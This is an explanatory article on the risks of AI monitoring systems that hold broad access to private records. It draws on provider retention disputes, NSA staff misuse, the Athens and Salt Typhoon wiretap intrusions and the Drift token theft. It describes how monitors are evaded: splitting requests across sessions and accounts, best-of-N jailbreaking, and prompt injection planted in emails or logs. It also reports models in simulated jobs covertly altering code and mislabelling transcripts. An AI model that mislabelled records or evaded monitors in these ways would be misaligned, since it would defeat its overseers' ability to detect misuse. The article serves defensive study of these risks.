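# Trusting a monitoring AI with broad access to private data

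## What a monitoring AI is and why its access makes it an insider

A monitoring AI, or monitor, is an AI system that reads records of what people or other AI systems did and flags possible wrongdoing. The records can be emails, chat messages, chatbot conversations, or software logs. The operator is the organisation that runs the monitor and sets its rules. Employers use monitors to catch fraud and leaks. AI companies use them to catch customers who use a model for crime and, more recently, to catch their own models misbehaving. A monitor has to read a lot of private material to do this, so it has the access that a thief or spy inside the organisation would want.

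Monitoring works in much the same way everywhere. The operator's system copies each record, such as an email or a question to a chatbot, into a store, where it may stay for hours, a month or years. A model reads the record, alone or with others from the same person, and scores how likely it is to show wrongdoing. If the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the monitor raises a flag, a notice that a record or an account needs attention. A reviewer may then open the record and find nothing wrong, or may suspend the account or call in the security team. Some monitors score each record as it passes and keep nothing. Those that use a store create an extra copy of everyone's records, and each flag shows part of that copy to another person.

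### Three settings

Most of the recent argument is about AI companies monitoring their customers. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, the company stores the prompts that customers send to its most capable models, along with the models' replies. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) look for patterns across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. When a classifier flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. Many business customers found the policy hard to accept, and by August its rival OpenAI was testing a safety system that does not retain customer data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews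 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Employers have had monitoring software for longer. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) examines what products from two vendors, Microsoft and Forcepoint, let an employer do, based on the vendors' documentation, training videos and marketing. Microsoft's tools can scan email, chat, voice calls, meeting transcripts and files for profanity and for signs of bribery, insider trading, data leaks or harassment. An employer can also train a custom classifier with samples of the kind of text it wants to find. Both vendors offer to continuously calculate a risk score for each employee and rank staff by it, and Microsoft suggests paying particular attention to people with poor performance reviews or a recent demotion. One Microsoft product can search up to seven years of past data. Christl's sources show what the software can do,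 but not how many employers use all of these features.

In the newest setting, the monitor watches AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as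 much computing power as the activity it monitors. This kind of monitoring can also expose private data, because an agent's logs hold whatever the agent worked on, which can include colleagues' messages and customers' files.

### Why operators want wide access

The running example, an invented firm with 10,000 staff, shows the scale. Each person produces 50 records a day, which makes 500,000 in total, and five of the staff are wrongdoers. Someone who spent half a minute on each record and read for eight hours would get through 960, so the firm would need more than 500 people doing nothing else. The five wrongdoers produce 250 of the day's records, and most of those are as ordinary as everyone else's.

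Speed alone is a reason to use a machine that reads each record once and then discards it. The argument for wider access is that some wrongdoing does not appear in any single record. Suppose one of the five is passing a client list to a competitor, a few names at a time, in forty ordinary-looking emails over a month. Finding that takes cross-session analysis, which looks for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts. This analysis requires retained data, meaning prompts, replies, messages or logs that the operator keeps for a time to analyse later.

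*Magnet* (2026), a paper on AI misuse of this kind, describes an attacker who splits a harmful goal T into individually harmless parts c₁, c₂, … cₙ, such that c₁ ∪ c₂ ∪ … ∪ cₙ = T. The attacker asks for each part in a separate session, so a detector that judges one conversation at a time would classify every session as harmless. *Magnet* proposes keeping a running union of the parts that each user has collected. Repeated requests and innocent sessions don't change the union, and parts are never removed from it. Another detector in the experiments, based on compression, did worse when innocent sessions diluted the history or when the attacker flooded it with duplicates. But the running union followed a single user ID, which assumes that the attacker would not spread the work over several accounts.

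Real attackers do spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, and of training their own models on the answers. One typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data. No reviewer would object to that prompt on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests. This is a company's account of its competitors. It also weakens the broadest claims about how much access a monitor needs, because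 Anthropic identified the companies largely from IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata (data about a message, such as its time and origin), which a monitor can examine without reading what people wrote.

Other patterns depend more on the text. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through, and each failed attempt looks minor on its own. Thieves also steal the login details of legitimate business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says such theft is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

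Anthropic had a retention policy to defend when it wrote that. OpenAI had the opposite interest, since it was promising businesses that it would not keep their data, yet its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also concedes that checking interactions one by one is not enough. Its examples are attackers who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or pass a threat off as routine research, and an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. Both companies have designed systems that can leave the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer's own reviewers, while OpenAI's also sends OpenAI a limited signal giving the type of activity and its severity. The companies' agreement is fairly good evidence that records need to be read together, at least to catch patient, organised misuse. A threatening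 email is visible in one record, so an operator who wants to catch only threats does not have this reason to keep a month of everybody's mail.

### Why the same access is dangerous

The monitor at the invented firm uses its account to read all 500,000 of each day's records. No employee does this, not even the chief executive or the head of security. Anyone who controls that account, or can change the monitor's instructions, can therefore see more of the firm than any human employee ever has.

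An AI with this kind of access can quickly be used to search the data it sees, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate them. To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, it had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the humans had typed in some 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers attack a model on purpose. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The audit was sensible, and it spared nearly all the contractors from having a person read their chats.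 But the method doesn't depend on the subject of the search, and with a different prompt the model could just as easily have searched the same text for people who had complained about a manager or mentioned an illness.

Misuse of this kind is also hard to notice. Security teams usually catch a stolen or abused account because it starts doing something odd. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet writes that an attacker with stolen credentials may at first look like the real employee, and that the warning signs come when the account connects to unfamiliar resources or leaves its normal workflow. Barlet is an executive at Illumio, which sells tools for containing such intrusions, but his observation is standard. A payroll clerk who opens 5,000 colleagues' mailboxes sets off an alarm, but a monitor does this as part of its normal workflow, and few resources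 are unfamiliar to it.

### The monitor as an insider

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an insider in *Defining Insider Threats* as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The insider threat is the danger that such a person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The cause may be malice, carelessness or an intruder who has taken over access that was legitimately granted.

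CISA defines an insider as a person, but others have extended the term to AI systems. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, counts AI agents as insiders. He adds that once someone or something is using valid credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes sabotage by models among the insider threats that companies must guard against. The paper itself treats rogue employees and misbehaving AI separately, but assesses both by means, motive and opportunity. A monitor has the opportunity by design, and its ability to read at scale gives it the means.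 The motive varies and may be someone else's rather than the monitor's own.

*Misuse by the operator* occurs when the monitor works as instructed but the instructions are abusive. Christl warns that employers could use these products to spy on staff, suppress dissent and target organised labour, and found that Forcepoint suggested "internal activists" as a group to watch. CISA's definition fits this case badly because it treats the organisation as the victim. When the invented firm's management searches for union organisers, the victims are the staff, and management may think the search benefits the firm. Misuse can also happen on a smaller scale, such as when an administrator looks up a former partner.

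An outsider may take over the monitor by stealing the password or key to its account, or by bribing someone who has it. Many operators buy their monitor from a vendor, which adds what CISA calls a third-party threat because it exposes the operator to the vendor's staff and to flaws in its software. An AI monitor can also be taken over through prompt injection, which does not work on human insiders in this form. An attacker plants text in an email or a log, and the model that reads it follows the attacker's instructions.

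Insiders can do harm through carelessness. CISA distinguishes negligence, in which someone knows the rules and ignores them, from accidents. A monitoring AI can leak records either way, for instance by sending a report to the wrong address. It can also stop monitoring without anyone noticing. In the Anthropic case, a single setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging of flagged traffic for eleven months, on platforms open to about 50,000 people. The Next Web quotes the company's conclusion that other similar failures it doesn't know about are now more likely.

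A monitoring AI might also act on its own. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in simulated high-stakes jobs and recorded some of them covertly changing code, assisting fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later events. The mislabelling is the most relevant here because labelling transcripts is most of a monitor's job, and one false "harmless" label is enough to remove a flag. Because the researchers constructed these scenarios, the results show that models can behave this way but provide little evidence of how often a working monitor would.

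### Accurate, secure, accountable

People who argue about monitors often conflate three questions. The first is whether the monitor is accurate, so that it flags wrongdoers and leaves others alone. The second is whether it is secure, so that nobody can steal its access or repurpose it. The third is whether the people who run it are accountable, so that someone outside their group can find out what they search for and make them stop.

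A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, and it can make matters worse. If the invented firm's managers use a highly accurate monitor to look for union organisers, it will find nearly all of them, where a poor one would have missed half. Strong encryption stops outsiders from reading the records, but it does not stop the managers, who hold the keys. An operator might publish its rules and admit outside auditors, yet still have a monitor that misses four of the five wrongdoers and flags hundreds of innocent people.

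The accuracy of monitoring also depends on the people who review the model's flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns), but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The document also treats access itself as a security problem, and reports that Anthropic had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data.

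Accountability tends to be the weakest point, because the operator usually decides how it will be held accountable. The workplace products that Christl examined include safeguards such as hiding employees' names from reviewers, restricting who can open a case and logging what investigators do, but the employer decides how far to apply them. At the invented firm, the managers who choose what the monitor looks for would also decide whether to record that choice, and the 10,000 staff would have no way to learn that the search terms had changed.

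## Who has misused or stolen monitoring access in the past

An operator has to plan for more than managers who quietly change the search terms. AI monitors are too new to have much of a history, but spy agencies, phone companies and software vendors have had similar access for decades, and some of the misuse and theft of that access is well documented. The people responsible include jealous employees, foreign intruders and thieves who stole from a supplier. A court has also lawfully ordered a company to keep private chats that its users had chosen to delete.

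### Staff who looked up people they knew

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign phone calls and emails. Its analysts can search what it has already collected or have the system start collecting a phone number's calls. In NSA (2013), a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the agency's inspector general listed 12 proven cases since January 2003 in which staff deliberately misused this access. Eight involved a spouse, a lover or a former lover.

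One woman targeted a number she had found in her husband's phone because she suspected him of an affair, and the system collected his calls. A serviceman spent part of his first day with access searching for six email addresses that had belonged to a former girlfriend. He told investigators he had wanted to practise. In the longest case, from about 1998 to 2003, an employee posted abroad targeted nine numbers belonging to foreign women and listened to the calls. It ended after a woman who was sleeping with him told another government employee that she thought he was listening to her calls. Another man searched a country's phone numbers to help himself learn the language.

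The cases came to light in quite different ways.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Delay, where the letter gives dates |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own admission, or a polygraph test | 5 | From less than a year to seven years |
| A review of audit logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same year in the others |
| The agency's compliance office | 1 | About a year at most |
| A tip from a colleague | 1 | About five years |
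| Not stated | 1 | Not stated |

When the audits caught improper searches, they did so quickly. But they missed some for years, and three of the five admissions came only around the time of a polygraph (lie-detector) test, which few employers could ask their staff to take. In 2004, an employee searched for his own home number and his girlfriend's "out of curiosity". The system blocked the first search because the number belonged to a US person and allowed the second because she was a foreigner. Nobody found out until he mentioned it in 2011, shortly before a polygraph. The software had checked whose number it was but not whether he had any reason to look it up, and most of the 12 cases lacked that second check. The FBI now makes its staff write down a reason before some searches for Americans' communications.

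Punishment was also inconsistent. Seven of the 12 retired or resigned before the agency finished disciplining them, and the letter records no criminal prosecution.

Keith Alexander, who then ran the NSA, told senators that 12 cases in ten years came to "essentially, one per year", and offered this as evidence that the agency's controls were good. The Guardian's *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows* raises the possibility that far more cases went undetected. The table supports this somewhat. If five people are on the list because they confessed, anyone who kept quiet and was missed by the audits is not on it. But the true figure could be many times 12 and still be a tiny share of the searches that NSA analysts run, so the letter is poor evidence about the typical analyst and better evidence about what a few people do when nobody asks them for a reason.

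### Outsiders who took over the wiretaps

Phone networks in most countries have a built-in function for tapping calls when a court orders it. In 2004, somebody took over that function at Vodafone Greece. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

A lawful tap normally starts when the police bring a warrant to the phone company. An employee enters it into a management program, and the switch, the computer that connects calls, copies the conversation to a second line where the police can listen. The program lists requested taps, and the switch lists running taps. A tap that appears only on the switch's list is probably illegal. A routine software upgrade in early 2003 had installed a working tapping function on Vodafone's switches, but the company had never bought the management program, so it had no list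 of requests to check running taps against.

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders planted their own software on three switches, and in October they planted it on a fourth. The software started taps directly and sent a copy of each call to mobile phones that the intruders had registered. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The software hid the tapped numbers in its own area of memory and apparently left itself out of the list of running programs. If the intruders typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the switch stopped logging what they did next.

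On 24 January 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from being delivered. The failures set off an automatic report. Vodafone called in Ericsson, which made the switches, and on 4 March Ericsson told Vodafone about the rogue code. By then, the taps had been possible for seven months. Vodafone removed the software within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders.

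Investigators then ran out of evidence. The switches' management systems kept transaction logs for only five days, because Vodafone wanted the disk space for billing data. In July 2005, another upgrade wiped the access logs on two servers, and the company later threw away visitors' books after keeping them for six months. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who did it, or whether anyone inside Vodafone had helped. The Greek privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

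Bellovin (2007) concludes in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* that logging matters to everyone who designs or runs a system, including those outside the security team, because the useful logs may exist for some other purpose. In this case, a report about undelivered texts exposed the intruders. The case also shows that a short retention period can protect the wrong people. Deleting the contents of calls after five days protects callers, but Vodafone was deleting the record of what people had done to its switches, which mostly protected the intruders.

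Twenty years later, a hacking group called Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese state, got into American wiretap systems. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires US carriers to build their networks so that the authorities can tap them with a court order. The group broke into at least nine US carriers and dozens of others around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), and reached the systems that hold wiretap requests at several US firms.

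Officials have said fairly little about what the hackers took from those systems. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA jointly reported that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information" covered by court-ordered requests. The FBI (2025) repeated these three items in a public appeal for tips. In November 2026, CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* summarized the officials' allegations as the theft of phone audio and a large quantity of call records. It is still unclear from these accounts how many wiretap orders the group saw.

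People disagree about how far the wiretap function was to blame. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at Georgetown University, told a House committee that CALEA had made the hack possible, The Washington Times (2025) reported. According to an FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), the hackers did enter the wiretap systems, but didn't always get in through them. At two of the carriers, they explored other parts of the network first and then moved into the wiretap systems. Blaze's argument therefore holds up better for what the hackers could take than for how they got in. The law had led each carrier to build a system that showed whom the government was watching, and at those two carriers the barriers around it did not stop hackers who were already inside the network.

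Many of the breached systems also lacked proper logging, which makes it hard to establish how long the hackers had been there. An earlier statement by the FBI and CISA indicates that the FBI spotted the activity and notified the companies. In December 2024, months into the investigation, officials still could not say for certain that the hackers were gone, and in February 2026 a senior FBI official still called the group a broad threat, according to CyberScoop (2026).

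The government had some warning before the hacks. In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA described "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden believes that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks, though that is hard to know. One weakness the report identified was SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange information. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used it for some early scouting, but that official and another said it was not how they got in. Because the report was kept secret, the carriers' customers could not judge the risk for themselves.

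The FBI has since lost surveillance data of its own. On 17 February 2026, it began investigating unusual activity on a system that stores records of whom its targets call and who calls them, but not what they say. Someone had got in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). Nextgov/FCW could not confirm reports of a Chinese link. The network also held personal details of people under investigation, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). John Fokker, a former Dutch police official, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign spy service could use such data to learn which contacts to drop or recall.

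A monitoring AI routinely produces a list like this. At the invented firm, the person leaking client names could check the list of flagged accounts to see whether anyone had noticed. A blackmailer could use it to find employees under suspicion, most of whom might have done nothing wrong. The flags take up far less space than the 500,000 records a day behind them, so they are easier to steal and may need stronger protection.

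### A chat tool with standing access

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to a company's other systems, often including Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records, using OAuth tokens that let one program into another without a password. Drift had standing permission to enter hundreds of companies' databases, and Salesloft kept all the tokens. Drift was not a monitor, and it had much less access than one would.

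Between March and June 2025, intruders had access to the account where Salesloft stored its code. They downloaded files, added a guest user and looked around. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the intruders used these tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft did not say how they had got into the code account, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

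Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, and The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats all 700 as having had data exposed, though Google said only that they might be affected. Even 22 is a lot of companies to lose data through one chatbot, and many of them knew a great deal about security. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft’s GitHub in March, and used stole tokens* names Google, Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among the victims. Their own defences did little to stop the thieves, who had stolen valid access tokens from a supplier. According to Security Affairs, the intrusion went undetected for six months. Cloudflare learned from its suppliers that it was affected.

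The thieves searched the stolen data mainly for passwords and keys to other cloud services, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack*. People leave passwords and keys in business records, emails and chatbot prompts, so a monitor's stored conversations would be a good place to find them. A thief who took those conversations could use them to break into systems that the monitor itself was never allowed to access.

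The Cloud Security Alliance blames broad permissions that last until someone revokes them. A company could have limited what the thieves got by giving Drift access to only the few kinds of record it needed. This remedy is harder to apply to a monitor, because the operator wants it to read nearly everything.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

Judges can also demand records, and encryption does not prevent this when the operator holds the keys. In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models without permission. The newspaper's lawyers wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence that it reproduced those articles, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting some of the answers. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted,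 which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many of the businesses that built products on OpenAI's models. It did not cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and replies after answering. An individual user tried to intervene, but Wang did not allow it. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June.

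On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving the logs of certain accounts that the news publishers had identified.

The publishers also got to see chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sampled chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so OpenAI would have had them without it.

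Nobody in this case stole anything or broke a rule. The users had relied on a deletion policy, which a court can suspend. Similarly, an operator that promises to delete its monitoring data after 30 days may intend to do so, but it cannot guarantee that a court will let it. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were better off because there was no stored copy for the order to preserve.

### What carries over to an AI reader

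The most common motive in the NSA letter, looking up an ex-partner, doesn't apply to a model, which is a point in favour of automated monitoring. The invented firm would otherwise need about 500 human readers, any of whom might get curious about a colleague. With a monitor, it might need a handful of administrators and a few reviewers who see only flagged records.

Those administrators can still be curious, though, and a monitor largely removes the limit that time has always put on human snooping. The NSA employee who tapped nine numbers had to listen to the calls himself. An administrator could tell the monitor to summarise everything a former girlfriend had written in the past year and have the result in minutes. Doing the same for 9,000 people would take only more computing power.

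Operators of a monitoring model also mostly can't rely on confession. Five of the NSA's 12 cases depended on someone owning up, but a polygraph or the risk of losing a pension won't push a model to confess, and it usually has no memory of what it read last week unless the operator gives it one. However, an operator can check a model in ways that no employer can check an analyst. It can record every instruction the model receives and every file it opens. If it has also kept the records and the same version of the model, it can run a suspicious search again. This works only if whoever controls the monitor cannot also edit the log. The Athens intruders could switch off the logging of their actions, and Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend protecting such logs from rogue software, for example by keeping them on a separate computer.

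The Athens case is the closest parallel to someone redirecting a monitor. The intruders used a legitimate function of the network, which went on working normally for months. They needed about 6,500 lines of code in a programming language that few people know, whereas redirecting an AI monitor might take one new sentence of plain English in its instructions. The check that Vodafone lacked would still work, because an operator can keep a list of approved searches and compare it with the instructions the monitor actually ran.

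Unlike an employee, the key to a monitor's account can be copied by a thief, and the real monitor will keep working normally. If the monitor comes from a vendor, the same theft can reach all of the vendor's customers at once, as it did with Drift. If 700 firms the size of the invented one bought the same product and let the vendor hold the keys, one break-in would expose 350 million new records a day. Running the monitor in-house avoids this, although a small firm may be worse than its vendor at keeping intruders out.

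These cases don't show how often monitoring access is abused, and together they surely undercount the abuse. Investigators learned of the Athens taps because of a bug, and of the 2004 search at the NSA because the man who ran it volunteered the information. With a more careful intruder or a less forthcoming analyst, the abuse would have gone undetected. Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet about the cases they find, and the NSA's list became public only after a senator asked for it. An operator's assurance that nobody has misused its monitor should therefore carry little weight if the operator keeps only five days of logs. It should carry more if the operator keeps full audit logs and tests whether its checks detect misuse by planting decoy records, which are false entries that no legitimate task would open.

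## Deciding how much data to keep and who holds it

Logs and decoy records help an operator notice misuse. The damage done before anyone notices depends on how many records there were to take, and the operator can estimate that before switching the monitor on:

records exposed = people × records per day × days kept × share readable

If the invented firm keeps every record for 30 days and an intruder can read all of them, a breach exposes 10,000 × 50 × 30 × 1 = 15 million records. Keeping them for a year raises that to 182.5 million. If the intruder can read only the 0.5% of records that the monitor flags, a breach exposes 75,000 records from 30 days of storage.

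Cutting retention from 30 days to seven would leave 3.5 million records in the store, a little under a quarter of the original number. Restricting someone to flagged records divides the number they can read by 200. The operator has to calculate the total separately for each person or program, because the share of stored records they can read differs. That share is 0.005 for a reviewer who sees only flagged records, zero for a burglar who takes encrypted disks without the keys, and 1 for the monitor's own account and anyone who steals it.

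The 75,000 flagged records need protection too. The monitor flags 2,500 records a day, but the invented firm's five wrongdoers produce only 250, so at least nine in ten flagged records belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Flagged records also tend to be kept longer than the rest. Anthropic's 30-day deletion rule, for example, doesn't apply to them. If the firm kept its flagged records for a year, it would hold 912,500 of them.

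The formula assumes a thief who copies the store once and leaves. An intruder who stays also reads new records as they arrive, so the days spent inside have to be added to the days kept. Short retention is therefore good protection against a quick theft but very little against an intrusion that lasts for months. The thieves who used Drift's tokens exported data for about ten days, which at the invented firm would expose 20 million records with 30-day retention and 5 million with none. The Athens intruders had access for about seven months. Over 210 days, an intruder at the firm would see 120 million records with 30-day retention and 105 million with none.

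### How long to keep records

Some wrongdoing takes weeks to show. An employee who leaks a client list in 40 evenly spaced emails over a month sends nine or ten of them in any seven days. If the monitor needs 20 to detect the pattern, the firm has to keep at least 15 days of email, and an employee who knows the limit can avoid detection by sending them more slowly.

Anthropic argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company does not claim detection requires 30 days specifically. Thirty days is a reasonable guess at how long a patient attacker takes, and an operator with different concerns could reasonably choose another period.

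The operator can also keep less than the full text. For each employee, the invented firm could delete the emails and store only a list of the clients whose details the employee had sent outside the firm, much as *Magnet* keeps a running union of the parts a user has collected. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system must retain something to detect behaviour over time, but that it can retain a representation of the activity. Once the firm deletes the emails, however, a reviewer can't check a flag against the original, and an innocent employee can't use it as a defence.

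The firm can keep different records for different lengths of time. It might keep message text for two weeks, and the sender, recipient and time of each message for three months. It should keep the log of what the monitor and its administrators did for much longer, because Vodafone's five-day limit on that kind of record defeated the Greek investigators.

Some operators now keep data for less time because people abused it. Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after police abused the data in dozens of cases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

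In the European Union, an operator must be able to justify how long it keeps personal data. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. An organisation must also collect data for specified purposes, not reuse it in ways incompatible with them, and not keep it in identifiable form longer than those purposes need. The organisation responsible for the data must be able to demonstrate that it follows these rules. Breaking them can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

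Article 5 doesn't say how many days data may be kept. The EU's Court of Justice applied it in a 2022 ruling on Digi, a Hungarian internet provider. Digi had copied customers' details into a test database after a server fault, then fixed the fault but left the copy in place. More than a year later, an ethical hacker used it to access the data of about 320,000 people. The court ruled that a company may make such a copy to test and repair its systems but may not keep it after the work is done. A monitor's store is also a second copy made for a limited purpose, so the invented firm would need to explain why it keeps data for 30 days rather than 15, and why it keeps full text rather than metadata.

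The GDPR can allow monitoring. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, recognises network security as a legitimate interest when the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the law when it reports that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The Next Web is more accurate in saying that retention by a provider is awkward to sign off under the GDPR.

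### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

Before June 2026, a bank or law firm that wanted to use a leading AI model could usually ask for zero data retention. On 9 June, Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even for customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The two share one underlying model, but only approved partners can use Mythos, while Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic called the new rule a conservative approach, and gave state espionage and extortion campaigns as examples of what it hoped to catch by retaining data.

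Anthropic's later evidence somewhat supports its case for the rule. In September, the company described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

Many business customers accepted the reasoning but still could not use the models, because letting another company hold sensitive data meant notifying all their own customers, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and auditing. Some must also follow rules on who may see legally privileged papers, market-sensitive information or drug safety reports. Anthropic says these customers saw value in having a person check the flags but needed that person to be one of their own staff.

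In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. But it called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation alone could be ordinary research. The Next Web reported that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

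Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

Anthropic had largely adopted OpenAI's position by 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Customers could keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, with no review by Anthropic's staff. More than 100 customers advised on the design. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large US banks worked on who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. Help Net Security notes that the feedback came from large buyers who had chosen to take part, and that security teams at these firms would have to staff the alert queue themselves.

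EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was testing Private Inference, which is meant to hide customers' text from OpenAI even while its models process it.

The outcome of the dispute casts some doubt on the word "essential". Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that from September, Anthropic let eligible customers go back to zero retention on the same models until EFS was ready, and that it had already said it would not extend the rule to the latest version of its Opus model. Perhaps Anthropic judged that a vetted bank using Fable internally was a small enough risk to leave without cross-session analysis for a few months, or perhaps it was losing sales. Either way, the dispute weakened the case for having the AI company keep the records, though the case for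 keeping them somewhere still stands, since both companies continue to do so.

### What applies in December 2026

Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, which now applies to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Mythos and Fable, still sets 30 days as both the default and the minimum retention period. CX Today's headline about a dropped requirement overstated the change.

EFS is optional and open only to eligible organisations. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate choices, so a firm that turns on only customer-owned storage has not excluded Anthropic's reviewers. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that EFS keeps the 30-day period and changes only where the data is stored, so the "zero" in the title refers to what the provider keeps.

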